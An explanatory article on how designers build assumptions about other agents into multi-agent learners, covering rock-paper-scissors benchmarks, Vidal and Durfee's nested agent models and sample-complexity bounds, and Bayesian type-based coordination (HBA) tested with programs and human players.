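# Built-in knowledge about other agents in multi-agent learning

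## What does it mean to build knowledge of other agents into a learner?

Multi-agent learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from experience while other agents act in the same environment. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a program that plays poker, a robot in a corridor full of people, or a language model that bargains on someone's behalf. An agent's best action depends on what the others do, but it often meets them without knowing how they behave. Its designer can supply some of that knowledge in advance or leave the agent to learn it. The computer scientists José Vidal and Edmund Durfee put this choice to designers in the 1990s. A "built-in assumption" is anything about the other agents that the designer fixes before learning starts.

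### A game against a stranger

Rock-paper-scissors is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Two players choose a move at the same time. The winner gains a point, the loser loses one, and a tie scores zero for both. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) turns the game into a test by repeating it 1,000 times per match against 43 programs, most of them hand-written, from two competitions of the early 2000s. The stranger in our example will be one of the simplest of these programs, R226bot, which plays rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%.

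The points are the agent's reward. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. R226bot's policy is to play the three moves with the same probabilities whatever has happened, while another program, Copybot, always plays the move that beats its opponent's previous one. A best response is a policy that earns the most against a given behaviour of the other agents. Against R226bot, rock earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points a round on average, scissors earns nothing and paper loses 0.4, so the best response is to play rock every time, which earns about 400 points a match. This policy is not the best response to every opponent, because one who expects rock will play paper and take all 1,000 points.

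A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a best response to the rest. In rock-paper-scissors, each player's equilibrium policy is to choose each move a third of the time. That policy averages zero against any opponent, and it is the only strategy guaranteed to avoid exploitation, according to *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*. But it also averages zero against R226bot, from which a player could have won 400 points. People can be exploited too, because they are poor at producing random moves. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, observed groups of players whose choices moved in persistent cycles, which equilibrium play would not produce. A learner that knows how its opponent tends to play can therefore score higher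 than one that plays the equilibrium.

An agent that starts with no such knowledge can use reinforcement learning: it tries actions, observes the rewards and shifts towards the actions that paid. Q-learning, a standard method of this kind, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each an estimate of the long-run reward for taking action a in situation s. After every step the agent corrects one entry:

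Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

In this formula, r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the actions b available in s′, α sets the size of the correction, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. No term describes the other player. "Trial-and-error learning" means learning this way, from rewards alone and without an explicit model of the other agents. The agent still needs others to play with while it learns, and these are often copies of itself, an arrangement called self-play.

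### Why other agents make learning hard

Q-learning's estimates provably converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation and the environment's rules stay fixed. R226bot meets the second condition because an opponent with a fixed policy is part of the environment, however randomly it plays. An opponent that is also learning does not. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) organises the whole field around this problem: the agent is looking for a best response to policies that change, partly because of what the agent does. If the agent learns to play rock and its opponent responds by switching to paper, the agent's estimates describe a policy the opponent no longer uses.

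Two agents that adapt to each other may never settle on fixed policies. *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation* illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, where the agents' policies can fall into low-dimensional chaos. How much this lowers their payoffs depends on the game and on how they learn. In one well-studied model of a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the policies keep returning almost to where they began, and the average payoffs still reach the equilibrium value. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* contrasts this result with its own model, in which the agents have strongly aligned interests and learn in steps of fixed size. Their average payoffs stay below the equilibrium level because they persistently fail to coordinate.

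Even if learning converges, an agent may fail to coordinate with a new partner, because a game may have several equilibria. Two people walking towards each other in a corridor can pass if both keep left or if both keep right. An agent that has learned to keep left will collide with a partner that has learned to keep right, however well each has learned. Both conventions earn the same rewards, so the agent can't infer from the rewards which one a stranger follows. It has to get that information by watching the stranger or from its designer.

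### The forms of built-in assumption

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues offer a definition that makes the forms comparable. They describe another agent by a function from the history of observations to a policy: given everything that has happened so far, this is how that agent now plays. An assumption about a stranger is then a set of such functions that the learner treats as possible, and a belief is a set of probabilities over them. For R226bot the function is constant, and for a learning opponent it is the learning algorithm itself. The smaller the set, the stronger the assumption. Roughly from strongest to weakest, designers use these forms:

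- A fixed behaviour. The designer writes R226bot's three percentages into the agent, which only has to compute the best response.
- A list of types. A type is one complete behaviour that another agent might have; the designer supplies R226bot, Copybot and a program that always plays rock, and the agent judges from the moves which of them it faces.
- An assumed decision rule. The agent supposes that the other pursues some goal and infers which. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey of such methods, cite a model of human players who weigh social factors such as fairness, with weights that the program learns from their play.
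- An assumed learning rule. WoLF-PHC, a descendant of Q-learning that adjusts its own learning rate, has convergence guarantees for self-play, and loses them when the other player behaves differently.
- A known symmetry. If payoffs depend only on how many players use each strategy, and not on who they are, an agent can keep a head count in place of a separate model of every player.
- A chosen population of training partners. The designer lets the agent practise against the 43 programs and adds no description of them.
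- A prior learned from human data, that is, starting probabilities taken from what people have written or done. Lanctot and colleagues gave the language model Chinchilla the task and the history of play as text, and countered whatever opponent's move it rated most probable. With no training on the game it averaged 201 points a match.

The ranking is approximate, since a list of a thousand types may rule out less than a training population of three. Other assumptions can appear in any of the forms, and Albrecht and Stone sort the literature by them: whether the other agent acts deterministically or at random, whether its behaviour can change, which parts of the history it reacts to, whether several agents choose independently of one another, and whether their goals agree. A designer who writes down a list of types also makes most of these assumptions, perhaps without realizing it.

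### Hard and soft assumptions

Assumptions about other agents differ in how much they claim and, separately, in whether evidence can overturn them. A hard assumption gives some behaviours probability zero, which no observation can change, while a soft one gives them a low probability that the learner can correct from what it observes.

Bayes' rule illustrates the difference. It turns a prior (the probabilities before the agent observes anything) into a posterior (the probabilities afterwards) by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. Suppose a designer expects a stranger to play rock 80% of the time and each other move 10%, and gives this hypothesis a prior of 99%, leaving 1% for R226bot. The stranger is in fact R226bot, and plays scissors three times running. Scissors is six times as probable under R226bot's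 policy (0.6 against 0.1), so the odds in favour of R226bot go from 1:99 to 216:99, and its probability rises from 1% to about 69%. If the designer had given R226bot a prior of zero, its posterior would have stayed at zero however many rounds they played.

Much of the theory assumes that a learner's beliefs do not rule out anything the other agent might actually do. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule eventually predict one another's play to any desired accuracy. As Albrecht and Stone explain, the proof requires players to assign positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive. A designer cannot check this condition for an unfamiliar agent, because its true probabilities are unknown. Modelling choices that look merely technical can also rule out possible behaviour. Assuming that the other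 agent acts deterministically makes its behaviour easier to learn and the learner's own moves easier to plan, but it excludes mistakes, which human players certainly make.

The same survey describes the soft alternative, a poker program by Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm. It begins with a complete model of its opponent, equilibrium play, and gradually shifts the model towards the frequencies it observes. So a very strong assumption can be soft. Conversely, an agent that stores only a head count assumes little about how anybody plays, but no amount of observation will let it represent that one particular player is unusual.

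### What trial and error leaves in

A designer who chooses trial-and-error learning still builds in assumptions about other agents. Plain Q-learning treats the other players as part of a fixed environment, so Hernandez-Leal and colleagues class it among methods that "ignore" change. The designer also decides what the agent observes, what counts as reward and whom it trains with.

Lanctot and colleagues trained Q-learning agents against a second learner of the same kind, varying only how many past rounds the agent could observe. They measured the agent's average score per match against the 43 programs and the most any one program won from it.

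| Agent | Average score | Largest loss to one program |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, sees 1 round | −531 | 995 |
| Q-learning, sees 3 rounds | −281 | 911 |
| Q-learning, sees 5 rounds | −90 | 406 |
| Q-learning, sees 10 rounds | −0.5 | 8.6 |
| Equal random play | 0 | 9.3 |

Giving an agent a short memory assumes that nothing older matters, and here that assumption failed badly. The agent that remembers ten rounds is as hard to beat as the random player in the last row, but it earns no more than that player does. Ten rounds allow about 3.5 billion distinct histories, while training ran to at most a million matches, or a billion rounds, so most of the agent's table was probably still blank. It may have been hard to beat because it had learned so little.

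Training partners mattered even more in the same study. IMPALA, a reinforcement learning algorithm whose neural network carries a memory of earlier rounds, reached an average score of about 16 at best when it trained against another copy of itself, and 220 when it trained against the 43 programs. Neither version started with an explicit model of an opponent. They differed in the training partners the designer chose, and the second agent's partners included the programs the researchers then scored it against.

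The best response to other agents depends on the rewards, even though rewards are not assumptions about those agents. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors, taken from an earlier experiment with people, that pays 3 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The equilibrium is still to play each move a third of the time, but the best response to a particular opponent can change. Suppose a stranger plays rock 35% of the time, paper 60% and scissors 5%. If a win pays 1, the best response is paper, which averages 0.30 points a round against 0.25 for scissors. If a win pays 3, the best response is scissors, which averages 1.45 against 1.00 for paper. Scissors both wins and loses more often than paper against this stranger, and a win now adds three times as much as a loss takes away.

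### Speed, final performance and robustness

Researchers compare agents with and without built-in assumptions on three measures, which can rank the agents differently. Speed of learning is how much experience an agent needs. Its formal version is sample complexity, the number of observations or interactions required to reach a given accuracy. Final performance is how well the agent does once it has stopped improving. Robustness is how well it does against agents unlike those it was built or trained to expect.

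The experiment by Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues separates speed of learning from final performance. They had language models from 2025 play 15 programs for 300 rounds a game and compared them with 411 people who had played the same programs. Against the programs that followed fixed patterns, the stronger models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1) came close to the best possible win rate sooner than people did, but by the end people were winning about as often. The models' advantage therefore appears in a score averaged over the whole game but would almost disappear in a score from the last rounds alone. A smaller model, GPT OSS 120B, won less often as the game went on, so more experience does not always help.

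Robustness has to be tested separately. One test measures exploitability, the most an agent can lose, relative to the game's equilibrium value, to an opponent that knows its policy. Because this takes a lot of computation, Lanctot and colleagues mostly approximate it by the agent's largest loss to any of their 43 programs, as in the table above. Another test keeps some opponents out of training. When IMPALA trained against 33 of the programs and then played the other ten, its average fell from 220 to between 120 and 130 points, still far above its average after training against a copy of itself.

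An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Regularized Nash Dynamics, a method that aims at equilibrium play, lost no more than 20 to 40 points to any of the programs and won roughly nothing from them as a group. The best learner in the study, which trained against both the programs and a copy of itself, averaged 258 points and lost at most 11. Greenberg, which Andrzej Nagorko wrote for the second of the old competitions, averaged 288 and lost at most 4. It has a set of hand-coded guesses about how an opponent might choose its moves, and plays whichever counter-strategy has done best so far.

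## How much learning does correct built-in knowledge save?

Designers build knowledge about other agents into a learner hoping that it will need less experience. In *Agents Learning about Agents* (1997), Vidal and Durfee calculated how much less it needs if that knowledge is correct. The reduction depends on which piece of knowledge the designer supplies, so they first separated the pieces.

### What agents at each level know

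Suppose two programs sell web searches to a buyer who always takes the cheaper offer. A 0-level agent has no model of its rival. It has only a single function that maps situations to its own actions, such as charging 9 when somebody asks for a search.

A 1-level agent uses one kind of function to predict what each other agent will do in each situation (the rival will charge 9) and another to find its own best reply to whatever the others do (if the rival charges 9, charge 8). It bases its predictions on the rival's past behaviour and does not model how the rival decides.

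A 2-level agent also models how the rival chooses its price. It has one function for how the rival replies to the price the rival expects (if the rival expects 9, it charges 8) and another for what the rival expects (a price of 9). The agent concludes that the rival will charge 8, so it charges 7. Higher levels continue the pattern. The hierarchy is adapted from the Recursive Modeling Method, an earlier scheme for nested reasoning that uses payoff tables and does not include learning.

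In *Learning Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy* (1998), Vidal and Durfee built some of these functions into their agents and had the agents learn the rest.

| Level | Knowledge | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Which action to take in each situation | Learned from rewards |
| 1 | Own best reply to the others' actions | Built in |
| 1 | What each other agent does in each situation | Learned by observation |
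| 2 | Own best reply to the others' actions | Built in |
| 2 | How each other agent replies to what it expects | Built in |
| 2 | What each other agent expects the rest to do | Learned by observation |

### Counting the possible models

Suppose that each agent has |A| actions and can meet |W| situations. There are |A|^|W| different tables that name one action for each situation, and each table is a possible model. The agent discards models that don't fit what it observes. A bad model, one that is wrong with probability greater than ε, fits a random observation with probability below 1 − ε. It fits m of them in a row with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If the agent starts with |H| possible models, the probability that any bad one survives is below |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to a small number γ and solving for m gives

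m = (1/ε) ln(|H|/γ)

After m observations, any model that still fits them is wrong at most ε of the time, with probability at least 1 − γ. This is a standard result of computational learning theory. Built-in knowledge makes |H| smaller, which lowers the m that this result requires.

A 1-level agent with its own best reply built in only has to learn to predict the other agents. It sees what they do, so every observation gives it a correct answer to learn from, and it chooses among |A|^|W| models. A 0-level agent observes only the reward for the action it took, not which action was right. It has to learn which of |R| possible rewards each action earns in each situation, so it chooses among |R|^(|A||W|) models.

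With four actions, 100 situations, two rewards (success and failure), ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the bounds are:

- 1-level agent: 10 × (100 ln 4 + ln 20) ≈ 1,416 examples
- 0-level agent: 10 × (400 ln 2 + ln 20) ≈ 2,803 examples

Correct built-in knowledge divides the bound on the number of examples needed by roughly |A| ln|R| / ln|A|, where |A| is the number of actions and |R| the number of rewards. This ratio is greater than 1 whenever there are at least two rewards. With two actions and two rewards, the bound is halved. With 20 of each, it falls by a factor of about 20, from 59,945 examples to 3,026. Watching several rivals takes no more rounds than watching one, because each round reveals every agent's action, but the agent must compute and store a model of each rival.

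The 1-level agent saves examples because it already knows its best reply to each of its rival's actions. It starts with no information about which actions the rival prefers and assumes only that the rival's action depends on the situation. If it also had to learn its best reply from rewards, it would need to learn what each of its actions earns against each of the rival's. There would then be 2^1600 possible models, and the agent would need about 11,120 examples, four times as many as the 0-level agent needs. Vidal and Durfee acknowledge that 0-level agents would learn much faster if agents had to learn everything.

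Knowing the best replies can also help an agent that learns by trial and error. The designer can delete from its table every action that is never a best reply, and fill in every situation where one action is best whatever the others do. Suppose this settles 40 of the 100 situations and leaves two candidate actions in each of the other 60. The 0-level agent now has 2^120 models to consider and needs about 862 examples. A 1-level agent that skips the settled situations has the same number of models left (4^60), so its advantage disappears. In a market where any price might be the best one, the designer can delete nothing and the 1-level agent keeps its advantage.

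The designer could also code the model of the rival. Only one hypothesis would then remain, so the agent would need no examples. This would be a hard assumption in the sense used earlier, because no example could correct it.

### When the other agents keep changing

These counts assume that what the agent is learning stays fixed, but it changes if the other agents are learning too. Vidal and Durfee model this as two alternating steps. The agent's error, e, is the probability that it takes a wrong action. Learning multiplies e by λ, which is 0 for an agent that learns everything from one example and 1 for an agent that never learns. Then the other agents change, and a proportion v of the agent's correct actions become wrong, which turns an error of e into v + (1 − v)e.

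Eventually the two steps balance. If e_max is the error just after the others have changed, learning reduces it to λe_max, and the next change must bring it back to where it was:

e_max = v + (1 − v)λe_max, so e_max = v / (1 − λ(1 − v))

The table compares a fast learner (λ = 0.6) with a slow one (λ = 0.8).

| Rate of change v | Error, fast learner | Error, slow learner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.048 | 0.023 |
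| 0.1 | 0.217 | 0.357 | 0.140 |
| 0.22 | 0.414 | 0.585 | 0.172 |
| 0.9 | 0.957 | 0.978 | 0.021 |

Fast learning helps most when the other agents change at an intermediate rate, and here the gap between the two learners peaks at v ≈ 0.22. If the others hardly change, both learners have time to adapt, and if nearly everything changes at every step, neither does.

These values of λ are illustrative, and real learners should have values much closer to 1. *Predicting the Expected Behavior of Agents that Learn About Agents* (Vidal and Durfee, early 2000s) gives a formula that converts sample complexity into a minimum learning speed. If both agents start with every action wrong, the formula gives λ of at most about 0.9984 for the agent that needed 1,416 examples and 0.9992 for the one that needed 2,803. The gap between the agents still peaks at about 0.17, but now at v ≈ 0.0012, when the right action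 changes in one of the 100 situations about every nine steps. Whether a rate of change is moderate therefore depends on how fast the agents learn.

The formula for e_max also treats v as given, but the other agents may be changing in response to the agent. The later paper illustrates this with a game in which two agents score only if they choose the same action. If they start with different actions and each immediately switches to what the other has just done, they swap actions every round and never match. If one agent always switches immediately, the second agent does best to keep its current action, and any learning by the second agent is counterproductive.

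A small simulated market showed a milder version of this. Two sellers learned by trial and error which of 20 prices to charge a buyer who always took the lower one. The researchers kept one seller's learning rate fixed and raised the other's. When its rival learned faster, the seller with the fixed rate saw its error rise before it fell. The error ended close to zero, as prices settled at the sellers' costs. The equations reproduced these curves, but this is weak confirmation because the researchers had picked the equations' learning rates by experiment.

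Once all the agents stop changing, v and the final error are both 0, however slowly the agents learned, and deeper models no longer help. Suppose the rival has settled on a price of 9, and the best reply to 9 is 8. The 1-level agent can replace its prediction and its best reply with a single entry, "charge 8", and act exactly as before. Vidal and Durfee prove that an agent can reduce models of any depth to a 0-level table and lose nothing as long as behaviour stays fixed. Behaviour may not stay fixed, though, since a new agent can always arrive. In *Learning in Multiagent Systems*, an overview of the field, Vidal warns that if everybody stopped learning, a newcomer that still learned could easily take advantage of them.

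### What modelling earned in a simulated market

The theory agrees with simulations that Vidal and Durfee had already published. In *The Impact of Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy* (1996), they built a simple version of a digital library at the University of Michigan, in which programs were to trade information services with one another. The 1998 paper extended the tests.

Each population had five buyers and eight sellers. A buyer announced what it wanted, every seller named a price between 0 and 19, and the buyer picked one, paid, and then discovered the quality. Each seller had a fixed quality, delivered it at a cost equal to that quality, and could change only its price. The buyer valued a purchase at three times its quality, minus the price. The researchers averaged the results for each population over 100 runs of 10,000 auctions.

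A 0-level seller kept a running average of the profit from each price. A 0-level buyer kept a running average of the value it had received at each price, so it could not tell a good seller from a bad one that charged the same. The 1-level seller learned only by recording the other sellers' recent bids and the prices that buyers had recently accepted. It used a built-in formula to estimate from these records how likely each possible bid was to win, multiply that by the profit, and choose the bid with the highest result.

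The benefit of modelling other agents depended on the rest of the population. In a market of 0-level agents whose sellers all offered the same quality, the price settled and a single 1-level seller had no advantage. As the sellers' qualities diverged, prices fluctuated and the 1-level seller began to win more often than similar 0-level sellers. The researchers could predict its success from price volatility, the number of times the price changed from one auction to the next divided by the number of auctions. The percentage of auctions it won rose linearly with volatility, along one of two lines depending on which prices the buyers preferred.

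This supports part of the theory. The 1-level seller gained nothing in a settled market and more in a changing one, but a straight line doesn't show the decline that the formula predicts when change is very fast. Volatility is also of limited use to a designer deciding whether a seller should model other agents. The seller could measure volatility, but to calculate from it what modelling would earn, it would also have to know that every other agent was at level 0, because the slope of the line changes with the population and, slightly, with the agents' learning settings.

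Some of the profit came at the buyers' expense. Sellers of cheap, low-quality goods could charge the prices of better goods because 0-level buyers judged by price alone. The 1-level seller did this most successfully. Buyers that kept a record of each seller's quality were not fooled. The 1-level seller still assumed these buyers were 0-level, and it earned less from them than a 0-level seller of the same quality did.

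Modelling also became less valuable as more sellers adopted it. The researchers converted sellers from level 0 to level 1 one at a time and compared two sellers that offered the same quality, one of which stayed at level 0. Once there were more than four level-1 sellers, the level-0 seller earned more than the other. The level-1 sellers were competing for the same opportunities and had taken most of one another's profit.

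A 2-level seller in a market of 1-level agents won the great majority of auctions, even against rivals whose goods were slightly better, but it lost its lead when their quality was more than one unit higher. The researchers gave this seller perfect models of all the other agents, so its success indicates the value of complete knowledge. An agent that had to learn those models would presumably earn less.

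### How many levels are worth having?

Vidal concludes that an agent's gains shrink with each added level, while the computation it needs grows exponentially. He attributes the shrinking gains to more capable agents bringing the market to equilibrium sooner, which leaves fewer mistakes to exploit. His claim that an n-level agent always does better among agents one level below it is too strong, because the 1-level seller gained nothing when every seller offered the same quality, and the simulations stopped at level 2.

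Other games show a similar pattern. Suppose you have often played rock in rock-paper-scissors. An opponent that has noticed will play paper, so you should play scissors; an opponent that expects this will play rock, so you should play paper. This kind of reasoning is often called theory of mind, and its order is the number of times one player's beliefs are nested inside another's. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) reports simulations in which agents of different orders competed at rock-paper-scissors, two five-move versions of it, and a bidding game in which each player has five tokens and must decide when to spend the valuable ones. In all four games, agents with first-order and second-order reasoning clearly beat opponents of lower order, but third-order reasoning added little.

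These were all zero-sum games. In cooperative games, compatible levels can matter more than high ones. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) gives language-model agents the same kind of hierarchy, in which an agent of order k assumes that its partner is of order k − 1. Two agents of the same order will both be wrong about each other's order, so the paper argues that an agent should infer its partner's order and adapt to it.

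How much computation each extra level adds depends on what the agents can see. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* introduced interactive POMDPs, the best-known successor to the Recursive Modeling Method. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a planning problem in which the agent can't fully observe its situation and has to act on probabilities. An interactive POMDP adds models of the other agents to what the agent is uncertain about, and these models may contain models of the agent itself. As Albrecht and Stone explain, agent A must solve B's planning problem for every model of B that it considers. Each of those requires solving A's problem as B sees it, and so on down to a fixed depth, where the remaining agents are treated as random noise. With ten candidate models at each step, three levels require solving 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 planning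 problems.

Planning can take much less computation if every agent can see the whole situation. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) presents a nested planner for that case, whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of levels. At the lowest level, the agent assumes that the other agent acts at random.

### Where the calculation stops applying

The 1-level agent learns quickly because it sees what everyone does in every situation. In a sealed-bid auction it might see only the winning price, and a robot's view of another robot may be blocked. Without those observations, it can't learn to predict what the others will do. The calculation also assumes that the other agent always does the same thing in the same situation. R226bot violates this assumption because it chooses its moves at random, playing scissors 60% of the time. The best single prediction of its next move is wrong 40% of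 the time, so no amount of data will bring the error of a model that always predicts one move per situation down to 10%. The 1-level sellers in the market avoided this problem by storing frequencies, but the count of |A|^|W| tables doesn't include tables of frequencies.

The theory also defines the right action as the one with the highest immediate payoff. A seller that undercuts its rivals today therefore counts as acting correctly, even if it starts a price war that costs it more later. The theory also treats all wrong actions as equally wrong, so a price that misses the best one by 1 counts the same as a price that misses it by 10.

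The numbers of examples are worst-case guarantees, and Vidal and Durfee describe the sample complexity as "a loose upper bound". If the 100 situations are equally likely and the agent just records what its rival does in each, it will on average have seen 90% of them after 230 observations, whereas the bound is 1,416. A smaller bound doesn't prove that an agent will learn faster, since the two bounds may be loose by different amounts. How much experience a built-in model saves in practice has to be measured, as in later experiments with robots.

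The calculation's most important assumption is that the built-in knowledge is correct. If the designer has coded the wrong best reply for 20 of the 100 equally likely situations, even an agent that predicts its rival perfectly will act wrongly 20% of the time, however long it observes. According to the bound, the 0-level agent needs about twice as many examples, but it can still get its error below 10%.

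## How does an agent choose among behaviours its designer has listed?

A designer who is unsure how a stranger will behave can list several complete behaviours, called types, and have the agent work out which one fits. John Harsanyi introduced types to game theory in 1967, for games whose players lack information about one another. AI researchers use them for ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent cooperates with partners it has not trained with or agreed a plan with.

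### From a list to an action

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, turned this idea into a general algorithm, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA). The second name is that of Richard Bellman, whose equation for planning over many steps the algorithm uses. It works as follows:

1. The designer lists the types. Each is a program that takes the history of play and returns a probability for every action the other agent could choose next.
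2. The designer gives each type a prior probability, often the same for all.
3. Whenever the other agent acts, HBA updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.
4. HBA chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, weighting each type by its current probability.

With one other agent, the update is

Pr(θ | H) = P(θ) L(H | θ) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) L(H | θ′)

Here θ is a type, P(θ) is its prior and H is the history so far. The likelihood L(H | θ) is the product of the probabilities that type θ assigns to the actions the other agent chose.

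The expected payoff of the agent's own action a is

E(a | H) = Σ_θ Pr(θ | H) Σ_b π(b | H, θ) Q(a, b, H)

Q(a, b, H) = Σ_s′ T(s, a, b, s′) [ u(s, a, b) + γ max_a′ E(a′ | H′) ]

The other agent's possible actions are b, and π(b | H, θ) is the probability that an agent of type θ takes action b after history H. Q, the long-run value of the pair of actions, is the immediate payoff u plus the value of the best next action, discounted by γ and averaged over the possible next situations s′, whose probabilities are T. H′ is the history extended by one step. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) analyses a version of HBA in which the agent also updates its beliefs inside each imagined future. An action that would reveal the stranger's type scores higher in this version because the agent can plan to use what it learns.

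Planning far ahead takes a lot of computation. If two players each have two actions, every extra round multiplies the number of possible futures by four, so ten rounds produce about a million.

### An update in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the designer expects a stranger to be one of three types, all equally likely. Noisy tit-for-tat copies the agent's previous move 95% of the time. Noisy always-defect cooperates only 5% of the time, by mistake. The coin-flipper cooperates half the time.

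The stranger now cooperates twice, each time after the agent has cooperated. The likelihoods are 0.95² = 0.9025 for tit-for-tat, 0.05² = 0.0025 for always-defect and 0.5² = 0.25 for the coin-flipper. The priors are equal and cancel out, so dividing each likelihood by the sum of all three, 1.155, gives the posteriors.

| Type | Prior | After one cooperation | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy tit-for-tat | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
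| Noisy always-defect | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| Coin-flipper | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Two observations have almost ruled out one type, but the coin-flipper is still plausible. Weighting each type's prediction by these posteriors, the agent estimates a probability of 0.85 that the stranger will cooperate next.

The agent's best choice depends on how far ahead it plans. Over a single round, defecting earns 5 × 0.85 + 1 × 0.15 = 4.40 points on average and cooperating earns 3 × 0.85 = 2.55, so it defects. But defecting now lowers the probability that the stranger cooperates next round to 0.15. Over two rounds, defecting twice earns 5.99 points on average and cooperating then defecting earns 6.95, so an agent that plans for both rounds cooperates first.

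### Why a long list costs little in prediction

A long list may slow the agent down, but if the true type is on the list, a short calculation shows that the harm is limited. The calculation uses the log loss of each prediction, −ln p, where p is the probability the agent gave to the action that the stranger then took. The loss is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one.

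Suppose there are N types with equal priors, and θ* is the true one. The agent's predictions for T rounds, multiplied together, equal the average likelihood of the types. That average can't be less than the true type's share of it:

p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T = (1/N) Σ_θ L(H | θ) ≥ (1/N) L(H | θ*)

Taking −ln of both sides gives

total log loss ≤ log loss of the true type + ln N

So not knowing the type adds at most ln N to the agent's total loss, however long it plays. In the example above, the agent gave the two cooperations probabilities of 0.50 and 0.77, for a loss of 0.95. If the stranger was tit-for-tat, an agent that knew this would have lost 0.10. The difference, 0.85, is below the limit of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. With 1,000 types, the limit is 6.9. Computation grows faster than this limit as types are added, because the agent has to run every program on the list at every step.

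With unequal priors, the limit becomes ln(1/P(θ*)), where θ* is the true type. The limit is about 4.6 if θ* has a prior of 1%, and there is no limit if its prior is zero.

An agent can make good predictions without identifying the stranger's type. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with two types that cooperate when the agent does, but may respond to a defection by defecting for ever. One does so with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. If the agent defects once and the stranger then defects for ever, the odds are 5 to 1 in favour of the second type. Both types now behave identically, so the odds stay at 5 to 1 and the agent predicts correctly without ever learning which type it faces.

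The limit also depends on the stranger keeping to one type. Suppose one type always plays A, another always plays B, and the stranger switches between them. Once the stranger has played both actions, both types have likelihood zero, and Bayes' rule can't give a posterior. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy add the probabilities a type gave to recent actions, with more weight on the latest, instead of multiplying them as the ordinary likelihood does. A type's probability can then recover quickly after a bad prediction. But adding is less accurate when the type is fixed. If the stranger always plays A and the alternative is a coin-flipper, multiplying drives the coin-flipper's probability to zero, while adding leaves it at one third however long they play.

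### Tests with programs and with people

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested HBA in level-based foraging, a game in which players walk around a grid collecting food. Every player and food item has a level, and players can pick up an item only if the levels of the players next to it add up to at least the item's level. In the main test, HBA and two teammates had to collect eight items on a 10-by-10 grid. HBA's list contained four simple rules, such as always walking to the nearest food.

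The researchers compared it with three algorithms that learned during the game. JAL (joint action learning) records how often each player takes each action in each situation and plans against those frequencies. CJAL, a variant, records these frequencies separately for each of its own actions. The third was WoLF-PHC, the descendant of Q-learning mentioned earlier. All the agents could simulate the rules of the game.

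HBA finished about 83% of 1,000 games, and the alternatives finished between 73% and 75%. In the games it finished, HBA earned more than twice as much per step as any alternative when it used ordinary Bayesian updating, and more than three times as much when it used the time-weighted sum. None of its four types exactly matched the real teammates, which could see only part of the grid or were themselves learning, and some of which changed their behaviour during the game. The list was close enough because even the learning teammates often ended up walking to the nearest food. Six people who each played all 1,000 games finished every one. They also earned more per step than a version of HBA that knew its teammates' true types, partly because they planned better.

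The researchers then tested HBA at a public science exhibition in London in 2012, where 427 visitors aged 9 to 72 played against it. The prisoner's dilemma was chosen by 186 visitors and rock-paper-scissors by 241. Each visitor played 20 rounds against HBA and 20 against a learning algorithm (CJAL in the prisoner's dilemma, JAL in rock-paper-scissors), in random order and without knowing which was which. HBA had five types for the prisoner's dilemma, including tit-for-tat, and six for rock-paper-scissors, including a player who copies the opponent's last move.

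HBA scored no more points than its rivals in either game. In over 28% of its prisoner's dilemma matches, however, both sides cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds, which never happened with CJAL. The two players' combined score was significantly higher with HBA, so the extra points went mainly to the visitors. HBA could plan for cooperation because each type specifies how a person would respond to moves the agent hasn't tried yet, while CJAL had only the frequencies it had seen.

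In rock-paper-scissors, HBA's winning rate was 53.7%, compared with 44.0% for JAL. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute the difference to HBA recognising changes in strategy faster. According to HBA's posteriors, people switched type every 2.5 rounds on average. But the probabilities would also shift this often if none of the six types described people well, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

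### Why the prior still matters

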